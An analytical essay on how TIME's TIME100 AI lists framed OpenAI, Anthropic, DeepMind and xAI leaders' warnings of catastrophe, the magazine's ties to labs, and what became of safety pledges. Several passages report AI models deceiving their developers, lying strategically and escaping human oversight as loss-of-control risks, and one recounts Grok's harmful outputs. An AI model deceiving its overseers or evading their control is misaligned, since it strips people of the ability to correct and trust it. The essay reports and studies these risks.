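# How TIME's lists of influential people in AI presented lab leaders' statements about risk, 2023–2025

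## What the TIME100 AI lists are and which lab leaders they named

The American magazine TIME publishes TIME100 AI, a yearly list of the hundred people it considers most influential in artificial intelligence. The first edition came out on September 7, 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and others followed in September 2024, August 2025 and August 2026. Each entry has a short profile. The list includes artists, regulators, scientists and campaigners, as well as the heads of frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models.

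Those lab heads are awkward to profile because several of them have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, while their companies compete to build it. TIME knew this when it started the list. Sam Jacobs, its editor in chief, introduced the first edition in a letter titled *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023). He recalled a May 2023 cover that asked whether AI could mean the end of humanity, and noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed that month's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A journalist with three or four paragraphs for such a person has to decide how much space to give the warning and how much to give the competition, and whether to discuss both in the same paragraph.

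### How TIME chooses

Jacobs wrote that editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources for the first list. They cut hundreds of nominations to a hundred names and interviewed nearly everyone they picked. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor in charge, wanted the list to include industry leaders driving the AI boom, people outside the companies who were working on the ethical questions, and innovators using AI on social problems.

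The method changed slightly in 2024. According to that year's editor's letter, TIME (2024), staff looked for new additions by interviewing their sources and consulting members of the previous list. Of the names on the 2024 list, 91 had not been on the 2023 list. According to the press release for the same edition, TIME (2024), industry leaders were among those the magazine asked for nominations. The 2025 release, TIME (2025), describes months of research and recommendations from industry leaders and dozens of expert sources. UVA Darden (2025), the business school of an economist on the 2025 list, adds that TIME's staff went through the year's main AI stories.

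People in the industry therefore help choose which of their peers are listed. It is hard to tell how much they influence the choice, because Jacobs published no scoring rule in 2023 or 2024 and did not name the nominators.

TIME selects people for their influence rather than their merit. Jacobs described the 2023 group as a map of power centers, made up of people whose "insights, desires, and flaws" would shape the technology. On that reading, TIME could list someone it thought dangerous. But the magazine also treats the list as an honor. It calls the people on it honorees, describes them as a community and holds dinners for them. Every lab leader's entry therefore both recognizes the person's power and honors them, and a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

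TIME gives other honors that are easy to confuse with the TIME100 AI. The general TIME100 is much older and covers every field. In *Influence that lasts*, Jacobs (2026) introduced an edition covering subjects from AI and climate to philanthropy and sports. Person of the Year is also a separate honor, and in 2025 it went to the "Architects of AI", whom Jacobs (2025) recognized as a force "for better or for worse". Altman was also TIME's CEO of the Year for 2023. Praise or blame that TIME published with one honor is weak evidence about the others, since the formats and often the writers differ.

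### The lab leaders, year by year

TIME sorts the 100 people on each list into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. In *TIME reveals the 2024 TIME100 AI list highlighting key figures*, Wu (2024) counted 15 Leaders, 25 Innovators, 36 Shapers and 24 Thinkers in the second edition. TIME applies the categories loosely. For example, it listed Lina Khan, then the head of a US competition regulator, as an Innovator that year.

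Because the categories are loose, a person missing from one may still be on the list. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was on the 2024 list but not among its Leaders. The file name of the portrait on TIME's *Dario Amodei* (2024) includes the label "Shapers", and the press release lists him among those returning for a second time. Mustafa Suleyman also changed category, from Leader in 2023, when he headed the start-up Inflection AI, to Innovator in 2024, when he headed Microsoft AI.

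The table draws on TIME's pages for the 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of *The 100 Most Influential People in AI*. Each cell gives role, category and author. A dash means the person was neither a Leader nor an Innovator that year, but may still have been a Shaper or Thinker. "Not on the list" means a news outlet reported that the person was absent from the whole hundred.

| Person | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
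|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | CEO, OpenAI; Leader; Billy Perrigo | CEO, OpenAI; Leader; Perrigo | CEO, OpenAI; Leader; Perrigo | CEO, OpenAI; Leader, with Greg Brockman and Mark Chen; no author on the list page |
| Dario Amodei | CEO, Anthropic; Leader, with Daniela Amodei; Will Henshall and Perrigo | CEO, Anthropic; Shaper; Perrigo | CEO, Anthropic; Leader; Perrigo | Co-founder, Anthropic; Leader, with Daniela Amodei; Perrigo |
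| Daniela Amodei | President, Anthropic; Leader, with Dario Amodei; Henshall and Perrigo | – | – | Co-founder, Anthropic; Leader, with Dario Amodei; Perrigo |
| Demis Hassabis | CEO, Google DeepMind; Leader; Perrigo | CEO, Google DeepMind; Leader; Tharin Pillay | – | – |
| Mustafa Suleyman | CEO, Inflection AI; Leader; Andrew R. Chow | CEO, Microsoft AI; Innovator; Harry Booth | – | – |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI; Leader; Chow | Not on the list | Founder, xAI; Leader; Booth | CEO, SpaceX; Leader; Perrigo |
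| Mark Zuckerberg | Not a Leader | Meta; Leader; Perrigo | CEO, Meta; Leader; Booth | Not on the list |
| Greg Brockman | President, OpenAI; Leader; Henshall | – | – | President, OpenAI; Leader, with Altman and Chen; no author on the list page |
| Lila Ibrahim | COO, Google DeepMind; Leader; Henshall | – | – | Chief AI Readiness Officer, Google DeepMind; Leader; Ayesha Javed |

Billy Perrigo wrote about Altman in each of the first three years and wrote or co-wrote all four profiles of Dario Amodei. A change of writer therefore does not explain any change in tone toward either man between 2023 and 2025, though it could explain one toward Hassabis, Suleyman or Musk.

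The table also shows that in 2025 TIME named nobody from Google or Google DeepMind among its Leaders or Innovators, although OpenAI had two Leaders (Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business) and Meta had three. A reader looking through the 2025 profiles for the labs' statements about danger would find a good deal about OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but would have to look further down the list for anything about Google.

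Herzlich (2024), in *No 'Time' for Musk*, a *New York Post* story, called Musk's omission from the 2024 list a snub and contrasted it with the actress Scarlett Johansson's place on the cover. The change was sharp, since the 2023 issue had carried both a profile of Musk and a long extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of him. But 91 of the names were new, so almost everyone from the first list was gone. The return of a few people, including Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman, needs explaining more than Musk's omission does.

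The 2026 edition drew a similar complaint. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) found it inexplicable that the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were missing while Paris Hilton was included. Viltovsky (2026), on the Russian site Lifehacker, noted that Zuckerberg was also missing and read the changes as a shift from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications. That is a guess about TIME's reasons, and the preference for new names would explain some of the changes.

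### What to look for in a profile

Framing is a writer's choice of what to emphasize, what to leave out, what to place side by side, and what to assert as fact. Because of these choices, two accurate profiles of the same person can leave readers with opposite impressions.

The profiles are so short that their writers had to leave out most of what each lab leader did and said that year. Perrigo's 2024 profile of Altman has four paragraphs, and the one of Amodei has three. When a topic gets a whole paragraph, that is strong evidence that the writer thought it mattered.

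Omissions are harder to use fairly as evidence, because a text that short leaves out nearly everything. An omission matters when the missing fact was public at the time and bears directly on a claim the profile makes. For example, a writer might credit a lab with a safety promise without mentioning that the lab had already broken it. Leaving out safety promises altogether is weaker evidence, though it still counts for something when the subject rarely talks about anything else.

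Jacobs opened the 2024 letter by placing two contrasting views side by side. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, praised what AI had done for the company's products. In the next sentence, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, expressed alarm at how much of AI depends on a few large companies. Jacobs did not say who was right and left readers to connect the two, but the placement makes Whittaker's concern read as an objection to Pichai's optimism.

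In the 2023 letter, Jacobs called Altman "perhaps the most powerful person in AI today", a claim TIME makes in its own voice. A few lines later, the letter quotes Altman's remark that he was "prepared for things to go super wrong at any point", and here TIME vouches only that he said it. Many sentences fall between these two cases. Writing that an executive is "worried" about a danger leaves open whether the danger is real, whereas writing that the executive is "aware" of it treats it as real. The difference is large for warnings about AI, because readers can take a quoted warning as a belief, a sales pitch or a personality trait.

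### TIME's ties to the labs

TIME has financial ties to two of the companies it profiles. Marc and Lynne Benioff own and co-chair TIME, and Marc Benioff is also chief executive of the software company Salesforce, which is an investor in Anthropic. TIME also has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.

In the 2023 letter, Jacobs wrote that the Benioffs and Salesforce had invested in AI companies, which he did not name there, and that TIME had disclosed the investments "where relevant". At the foot of its 2024 profile of Amodei, TIME stated that Anthropic's investors include Salesforce and that Benioff runs Salesforce. At the foot of *Sam Altman* (2024), TIME disclosed that an agreement lets OpenAI use TIME's archives, but did not mention there what TIME gets in return. In the 2024 editor's letter, Jacobs wrote more generally that media companies "like TIME" were partnering with AI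 companies to explore new business models.

The owner gains if Anthropic does well, while the magazine's agreement with OpenAI gives it a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Despite that agreement, the 2024 profile of Altman is much the harsher of the two. Perrigo wrote about Altman's firing, newspaper investigations into his apparent conflicts of interest and a dispute over what departing employees could say. The contrast could reflect the owner's stake in Anthropic, but Altman had also had a far more turbulent year, and the two profiles alone aren't enough to separate those explanations.

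A Salesforce executive also appeared on each of the first three lists: Clara Shih in 2023, Silvio Savarese in 2024 and Adam Evans in 2025. In September 2024, TIME announced that it would moderate a series of talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, and that a special print edition of the TIME100 AI issue would be handed out there. The speakers were to include Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, in which Salesforce had invested.

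TIME also has an interest in its sponsors. It listed the consulting firm Cognizant and the chipmaker Qualcomm among the partners for its 2025 dinner, and the chief executives of both were among that year's Leaders. The State of AI (2026), a small site that follows the industry, reported that Cognizant was a partner again in 2026. None of this shows that anyone bought a place. Qualcomm's chief executive is a plausible choice for any list of this kind, and neither company is a frontier lab. But the partnerships do show that the list is an events business as well as journalism, and that business needs prominent people to keep attending.

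### A tribute by an investor

The general TIME100 can work quite differently from the AI list. For example, the actor Ashton Kutcher, a co-founder of the investment firm Sound Ventures, wrote Dario Amodei's 2025 entry. According to the author note under Kutcher's *Dario Amodei*, the firm invests in Anthropic.

Kutcher's piece is entirely praise. He called Amodei kind, compared him to a master bridge builder who tests every beam before letting anyone cross, and wrote that while others race to deploy more powerful systems, Amodei "deliberately applies the brakes". Kutcher didn't mention that Anthropic was also racing to deploy such systems, which bears directly on his claim and which TIME had reported the year before. In the 2024 profile, Perrigo wrote that Anthropic's newest model was by some measures the most powerful one available to the public when it launched, and put the company's expected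 revenue for the year at nearly $850 million. Perrigo also explained Amodei's argument for building dangerous systems in order to make them safe, and commented that it "may be true, but it's also good for business".

Readers of Kutcher's tribute to Amodei learned that Kutcher had money in the company. But the tribute gives his opinion of Amodei, not that of TIME's own reporters.

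## How the profiles presented warnings of extinction and loss of control

The gravest warning that most of these leaders have publicly endorsed is a one-sentence statement released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signatories agree that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In his 2023 letter, Jacobs called the statement startling and wrote that hundreds of leading scientists and chief executives had put it out. He named only Altman among them, but Hassabis, Suleyman and both Amodeis also signed. Musk and Zuckerberg did not, although Musk had signed an open letter two months earlier that asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

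The head of a lab could sign the statement without much difficulty, because it contains no probability, no date and no request that anyone stop building anything. It also doesn't specify how AI would kill everyone.

People who fear extinction from AI usually have loss of control or misuse in mind. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can correct it. In misuse, people use AI to do harm, for instance by getting a model to help them design a virus. Both can also happen on a scale too small to cause extinction, so when a journalist reports that an executive worries about terrorists using AI, readers can't tell from that whether the executive thinks extinction is possible.

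The word "extinction" does not appear in six of the TIME100 AI profiles: Altman's for 2023 and 2024, Amodei's and Hassabis's for 2024, and Musk's for 2025 and 2026. "Existential" appears in two of the six. TIME's writers describe loss of control more fully than any other danger, and sometimes with more conviction than the person they are profiling does.

### Sam Altman

Perrigo begins TIME's 2023 profile of Altman with reassurance, writing that Altman thinks people are smart and adaptable enough to cope with increasingly powerful AI, as long as labs release it safely and in small steps. "We can manage this," Altman told the magazine in May 2023, the same month he signed the extinction statement.

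A person can expect society to cope and still think that a small chance of extinction deserves the attention of governments. But Perrigo gave readers only the reassuring half of what Altman had said that month. The omission is significant because Altman's signature was public, Jacobs mentioned it in the same issue, and it bears directly on how confident Altman really was. Jacobs's letter partly makes up for the omission, because a reader of the print magazine could find the signature there, but someone who reached the profile through a search engine probably wouldn't.

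Perrigo himself described the danger. He asked what would happen when AI systems could make complex plans, deceive their users and operate without human oversight, and wrote that the leading companies might soon be able to build such systems. He explained that this is hard to prevent because developers find out what a machine-learning system can do only after they have built it, unlike ordinary software, which programmers write for a specific purpose. He wrote that more powerful systems are more dangerous and that "even the smartest minds in computer science don't know how to reliably constrain them."

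Perrigo's warning about loss of control is stronger than anything Altman says in the profile. It also carries more weight because Perrigo is a reporter, and readers who suspect executives of exaggerating their products' power have no such reason to discount what he writes.

Perrigo began the next paragraph with "To its credit" and praised OpenAI for working on the problem, citing a training technique that made ChatGPT less toxic and a new pledge of computing power for research on controlling much smarter systems. Because the danger comes first, it serves as an introduction to the company's efforts against it. But Perrigo added that the technique was imperfect, since it relied on low-paid workers and did not stop chatbots from giving false answers.

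Perrigo's verdict on Altman's optimism is less convincing. He wrote that the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had proved Altman right, "at least so far", because humanity had adapted to them without collapsing. But Altman was worried about systems that could deceive people and escape oversight. The fact that people got used to a chatbot that writes essays is very weak evidence that they could handle such a system.

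TIME had shown more of Altman's alarm a few months earlier. Felsenthal and Perrigo (2023), in *100 Most Influential Companies 2023*, wrote that he had "lately become known for talking up the risks of AI" but was most animated when discussing AI's possibilities. "Talking up" suggests slight suspicion, since people usually talk up something they are selling. Still, the story reported that Altman was known for his warnings, which the September profile did not.

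TIME's second profile of Altman, in September 2024, no longer discussed catastrophic risk, either in his words or in Perrigo's. Perrigo focused instead on whether people could trust Altman. This was a better choice than discussing superintelligence again, since the board that fired Altman had accused him of dishonesty.

Perrigo left out why Altman's honesty matters so much. He reported that several senior safety researchers had resigned and that one of them claimed safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he didn't explain what those researchers were trying to keep safe, and a newcomer could easily suppose that they worked on preventing offensive chatbot replies. A chief executive misleading his board would be a more serious matter at OpenAI than at a food-delivery company because, as Perrigo had written a year earlier, nobody knows how to reliably constrain what OpenAI may build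 next.

The only large danger Altman raises in the 2024 profile is geopolitical. Perrigo summarized an article in which Altman argued that democracies must invest in AI hardware and cybersecurity to succeed against authoritarian governments, while working with China on global norms.

In 2026 Altman shared an entry with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Mark Chen. Mulko (2026), on the Russian news site Vesti, translated a passage about their plans for the company. The plans include frontier models, superintelligent personal assistants, chips, data centers, consumer devices, and a new emphasis on safety and alignment, which means making AI systems act on human goals and values. The passage lists alignment last, as one more ambition, and does not explain what might go wrong without it. Mulko quoted only a few lines, though, and the rest of the entry may be more explicit.

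### Dario and Daniela Amodei

TIME presented Altman as an optimist on its first list and described the Amodeis partly by their lack of optimism. A library catalog quotes an extract from the Amodeis' joint 2023 profile, which it credits to Mandel, Park and colleagues (2023). The extract describes the two as "notably less outspoken than other AI luminaries" about AI's potential benefits, and says they believe their approach to alignment is safer and more responsible than their competitors'. It is too short to show whether the profile also named a catastrophe.

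TIME's 2024 profile of Dario Amodei is the clearest of the six about what its subject fears. Perrigo spent most of a paragraph describing three fears. Amodei worries that humans may lose control of AI if it becomes smarter than they are, and that before then, terrorists or other non-state groups could use it to make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. He is also "painfully aware" that a superintelligent AI might not have humanity's interests at heart.

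Perrigo distinguished misuse from loss of control and gave a rough order in which they might arrive. He used "worried" and "concerned" for the first two fears but "aware" for the third, which implies more strongly that the danger is real. Few readers are likely to notice, but this wording brings TIME closest to endorsing the most speculative of the three.

Perrigo then explained why Amodei builds such systems anyway, discussed Anthropic's revenue, and returned to the danger with his own assessment. He wrote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was by all accounts "generally safe" and that AI did "not yet" pose the "existential" threats that much of the company's staff, among others, feared.

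This sentence doesn't contradict Amodei, whose fear in the profile is about what may happen "one day", though it can sound like a rebuttal on a quick reading, partly because of the quotation marks around "existential". Few people who worried about extinction in 2024 thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model Perrigo was discussing, could cause it. By writing "not yet", Perrigo even concedes that the stage may come. The sentence usefully corrects readers who think the danger has already arrived, but others may think that Perrigo has checked Amodei's fears and found them overblown. Perrigo cited no tests or experts for the claim, only "all accounts".

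The rest of the profile is about Anthropic's safety measures. Like the 2023 profile of Altman, it moves from the danger to the company's response. But Perrigo put a dry remark about business between the two, which makes the move less flattering to Anthropic.

### Demis Hassabis

TIME's coverage of Hassabis shows how much the format can change a warning. In January 2023, eight months before the first list, he gave an interview for *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023), which introduced his comments as "a stark warning". He said AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage human civilization. He wanted competitors to slow down, and rejected Facebook's old motto about moving fast and breaking things. He compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material.

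The 2024 list contains very few warnings of extinction or loss of control. In *Demis Hassabis*, Pillay (2024) reports Hassabis's belief that no technology will ever do more good than AI, "but only if" people build and use it properly. The profile ends with his hope that AI's effects on human relationships will mostly be good, and his remark that society needs to keep an eye on them. Neither Pillay nor Hassabis says what happens if someone builds AI badly. Pillay spends most of the profile on DeepMind's achievements, including a demonstration in which an AI assistant remembers where a woman left her glasses.

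Hassabis may simply have spoken more mildly about risk that year. The "only if" came from a talk hosted by a payments company, and its audience might not have wanted to hear about the end of civilization. But Pillay did not use the January 2023 interview in TIME or Hassabis's signature on the extinction statement, though both were available to him.

Hassabis was still worried the next spring, when TIME profiled him at greater length for the general TIME100 rather than the AI list. Perrigo (2025) wrote in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* that Hassabis spends much of his time on risks, which Perrigo sorted into two groups. The first is misuse, such as a rogue state or terrorists using AI to make a deadly virus. To prevent this, Hassabis proposes testing models for dangerous abilities, releasing them gradually and keeping their weights private. The weights are the numbers that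 make up a trained model, and a company can't take the model back once it has published them.

The second group concerns AI systems that act on their own, for example a chatbot that deceives the people who made it. Perrigo admitted that this "may seem like science fiction" but argued in his own voice that readers should take it seriously. He explained that computer scientists do not write language models line by line and keep discovering new behaviors in them. He added that researchers had already caught current models lying strategically. He called making such systems reliably act on human values "an unsolved scientific problem" and said better models would probably make it worse. He quoted Hassabis only after making this case. Hassabis asked how people could "stay in charge of those systems" and called it an extremely difficult challenge.

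Perrigo's piece on Hassabis gives a fuller account of how people might lose control of AI than anything else TIME published on these leaders in the three years. He explained how this could happen, gave some evidence that the problem had begun to appear, and included the view of a person building the technology. He did not follow this with reassurance. The piece then turns to international cooperation. Hassabis thinks it is necessary because careful companies can't stop careless ones, but Perrigo thought it was getting less likely as the United States and China raced each other.

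Perrigo also asked whether readers should trust Hassabis to handle the danger. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis insisted on a contract clause that kept DeepMind's technology out of military use. The clause later disappeared, and Google was selling DeepMind's AI to militaries, including Israel's. Hassabis said DeepMind had changed its position because the world had become much more dangerous. Perrigo wondered "what compromises might he make" once human-level AI was close. The profile connects its doubts about Hassabis to the danger of the technology, while the 2024 profile of Altman does not make that connection.

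The ending of Perrigo's profile of Hassabis is weaker. Perrigo wrote that the fate of human civilization might be at stake, but closed by saying that Hassabis was playing "the highest-stakes game of his life", which somewhat neglects the risk to everyone else.

Length explains only part of the difference from 2024. This article is several times as long as Pillay's, but Perrigo fitted loss of control and weapons into a three-paragraph profile of Amodei in 2024, so Pillay could have included a sentence on either. TIME named nobody from Google among its AI Leaders or Innovators in 2025, so a reader who followed only those parts of the AI list would have missed the magazine's best account of Hassabis's fears.

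### Elon Musk

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of the others, but his 2025 profile doesn't mention those warnings. In *Elon Musk*, Booth (2025) covered the size of xAI's Memphis data center, its fundraising and the scores of its newest model, Grok 4. The concerns he raised were air pollution from the data center's gas turbines and Musk's effort to make Grok "maximally truth-seeking". He then described an update that caused the chatbot to praise Hitler and produce graphic rape narratives. Booth was right to report these harms, all of which had already happened.

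Booth wrote that Musk had founded xAI to offer an alternative to OpenAI, whose chatbot Musk has called "woke". That is accurate, but it makes the rivalry sound purely political. A year later, in TIME's *Elon Musk* (2026), Perrigo described an older motive. When Musk invested in DeepMind and helped found OpenAI, he said he did so because of "the technology's existential risks".

Perrigo continued, "Today, his view is less clear." He then quoted Musk's opinion that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and his remark that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." Perrigo did not comment on this remark, in which Musk treated a bad outcome for humanity as something he would want to witness.

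Musk made the remark about humanity at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. Booth's profile, published the following month, instead quotes his boast at the same launch that Grok 4 was better than PhD level in every subject. Readers of the list didn't see the remark about humanity until a year later.

The 2026 profile also gives readers some evidence for judging Musk's conduct. Perrigo reported that xAI had strengthened its safeguards two weeks after it emerged that people were using Grok to make sexual images of women and children without consent. He also reported that xAI had dropped to seventh of nine companies in a safety ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. None of the nine scored above C+. TIME published this criticism although its owner, Marc Benioff, is an investor in Musk's company. TIME disclosed the investment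 below the profile.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics would prefer less about extinction in the profiles. They argue that talk of a speculative catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake images and badly paid work.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about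 immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that readers have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for other subjects. They are weaker evidence against other versions, because participants read a few headlines rather than months of coverage about doom, and the experiments measured the concern of ordinary people. Ministers' time and editors' space are limited, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects for them.

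TIME's profiles tend to cover present harms more than extinction, which is limited evidence against the editor's claim that warnings of extinction crowded out present harms. Booth's paragraph of concerns about xAI is entirely about present harms, and Perrigo brought up low-paid workers and false answers while praising OpenAI. In the January 2023 article on Hassabis, TIME listed racist chatbot output and sexualized selfies in the same paragraph as deadly chemicals and state hacking. Six profiles are a small sample, but the rest of the list is unlikely to change the result much, because TIME set out to include people outside the companies who work on the ethics of AI.

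Alarm may also have helped put AI on the political agenda. In the 2023 profile of Altman, Perrigo wrote that lawmakers had begun to discuss regulation seriously, driven equally by fear and awe. Jacobs recalled that a March 2023 TIME essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, led to questions in the White House press room about the government's plans for AI. TIME was describing its own subject and its own influence, so these claims deserve some skepticism.

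In the profiles of Musk in 2025 and Altman in 2024, scandals and present harms crowded out catastrophic risk, rather than the other way around. I suspect this is mostly because a reporter can check whether a turbine is polluting Memphis or a chatbot has praised Hitler, and can ask the company to respond, but can't check a loss of control that hasn't happened yet.

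## How the profiles presented safety commitments, and what became of them

A lab's safety promise can be compared with what the lab did next, unlike a forecast of catastrophe, which nobody can check in advance. TIME's profiles credit labs with several kinds of safety work, often in a single approving paragraph, though some kinds require much more of a company than others.

A research method, such as a way of training chatbots to be less toxic, doesn't commit a lab to anything and may also improve its product. A promise of resources requires a sacrifice, since chips used for safety research can't also train the next product, but a lab could keep the promise in full and still release a dangerous model. A testing arrangement lets outsiders examine a model before release, though the lab may ignore what they find. A rule about when to stop is the most demanding of the four, because following it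 could mean giving up a launch.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

TIME's 2023 profile of Altman reported that in June OpenAI had announced it would devote 20% "of its substantial computing-power resources" to "superalignment", the problem of ensuring that AI far smarter than people acts in humanity's interests. Most readers would take this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, for as long as the work lasted.

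OpenAI had promised less than that. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which came out on July 5 and not in June, pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that day and 1,000 by 2027, the pledge would cover only 20 units, or 2% of the later total. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem as a whole, not just to its new Superalignment team. It called the team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

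OpenAI's plan depended on the pledge. The company wanted to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on alignment research. The company hoped to solve the core technical problems of alignment within four years.

TIME also praised OpenAI for tackling the unsolved problem of constraining powerful systems. Its first example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. But OpenAI had written in the same announcement that this technique relies on people being able to supervise the AI, and that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". TIME mentioned two other weaknesses, low-paid labor and false answers, but left this one out. The omission is a worse fault than the loose wording about the 20%, because this weakness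 concerned the very problem TIME was discussing.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and the company reassigned the remaining staff. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), a *Fortune* story, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got anything close to 20%. The team received its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. One of the six said nobody had explained how to calculate the promised share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

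On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, because three of the four years remained. All six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources backed his account. This is strong evidence that the team was short of computing power, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge as worded, mostly because the pledge's vagueness makes it hard to say what would have broken it.

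In reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described their approach to safety. As Kahn summarized it, they would put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful ones safe. This was a change of plan, since OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to work on systems that didn't exist yet.

### What the 2024 profile of Altman did with this

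TIME published its second profile of Altman more than three months after Kahn's story. Billy Perrigo, who wrote it, reported the resignations and quoted Leike's complaint about "shiny products" without naming him, but mentioned neither the 20% pledge nor the end of the team. Perrigo had praised the pledge a year earlier, so someone who read both profiles would have learned about the pledge but not what became of it. He had only four paragraphs, but he could have covered this in one clause, which would have given readers a fact to consider alongside a former employee's grievance.

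TIME wrote that "several" senior safety researchers had resigned, which was accurate but gave little idea of the scale. Ten days earlier, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) had reported that OpenAI had lost nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at any mental task.

The profile gave more space to OpenAI's exit agreements. TIME described a clause that would have stopped departing employees from selling their equity if they disparaged the company, and reported that whistleblowers had asked the US financial regulator to investigate. Kahn described harsher terms, under which OpenAI could take back shares that people had already earned if they criticized it or even acknowledged that the clause existed, and anyone who refused to sign would also lose their equity. Altman said he had not known about the provision,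 was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and would fix the paperwork. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. TIME ended its paragraph with his denial.

TIME presented the agreements as one more reason to question Altman's honesty. The agreements also make broken safety promises harder to discover, because an employee who risks losing a fortune by speaking is unlikely to reveal them. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because of that risk.

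The next paragraph of the profile says that Altman "does not appear to be going anywhere", and then mentions a new safety committee. TIME wrote only that the committee "said it would" assess and strengthen the company's measures, which leaves open whether it did. But because the committee comes up right after the remark about Altman's future, it reads mainly as a reason he would keep his job. The profile doesn't say who sat on the committee or whether it could block a release.

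A few lines later, TIME cited GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest chatbot model, as proof that the company was still ahead. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. But according to three anonymous sources in a Sun Journal article, some of its safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May 2024, and the company invited employees to a party for the model before testing had begun.

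### Anthropic's research and the British tests

TIME's first list included a joint profile of Dario and Daniela Amodei, the opening of which is available on the digital newsstand Magzter. In that opening, TIME (2023) credited Anthropic with two research methods. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out what is happening inside a model, which TIME compared to a brain scan. In Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles and the model learns by judging its own answers against them.

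TIME wrote, with suitable caution, that the interpretability research "aims to" make such a scan possible. But it then wrote that Anthropic had embedded "those approaches" in its chatbot, Claude 2. A company can build a training method into a product, but a scan still in development doesn't protect anyone yet. A customer could easily have concluded that Anthropic had already looked inside Claude 2 and found it safe.

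Anthropic was still using both methods in 2026. In its safety policy that February, the company wrote that a public constitution shaped its models and that it planned to use interpretability when assessing the behavior of much more capable ones. This is a better record than OpenAI's on its 20% pledge, but Anthropic had good reasons to continue this research anyway.

TIME's 2024 profile of Dario Amodei reported that Anthropic had let the AI Safety Institute, a British government body, test a version of Claude 3.5 before its release, and was "the first AI company to publicly state it had done so". Another lab could have done the same thing earlier without announcing it. TIME did not report what the institute found, how long it had for testing, or whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. The profile therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to allow outside testing, but readers can't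 tell from it whether the tests made Claude any safer.

The Hertz Foundation's *Balancing AI Innovation and Safety*, an admiring article about Amodei, noted that an AI Safety Institute founded in November 2023 had announced collaborations with both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

### Anthropic's rule for stopping

In the 2024 profile, TIME also called Anthropic the first lab to commit to safety measures "proportionate to the risks of new models" before training those models, and added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with similar policies. TIME was describing the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, but did not name it.

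*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI, describes how the policy worked. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and listed the safeguards each one required. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, widened the exception to cover a rival that was merely about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

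TIME's summary was accurate, but it left out Anthropic's promise to pause work while competitors carried on, which was the part that could have hurt the company. Such a promise is much more unusual than one to take "proportionate" measures, which sounds like good management. Readers would have needed to know about it to understand what Anthropic later gave up.

Anthropic dropped its flagship safety pledge on February 24, 2026, in a change first reported by TIME. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's story, described the pledge as the "central commitment" of Anthropic's safety policy, but TIME's 2024 profile had not mentioned it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

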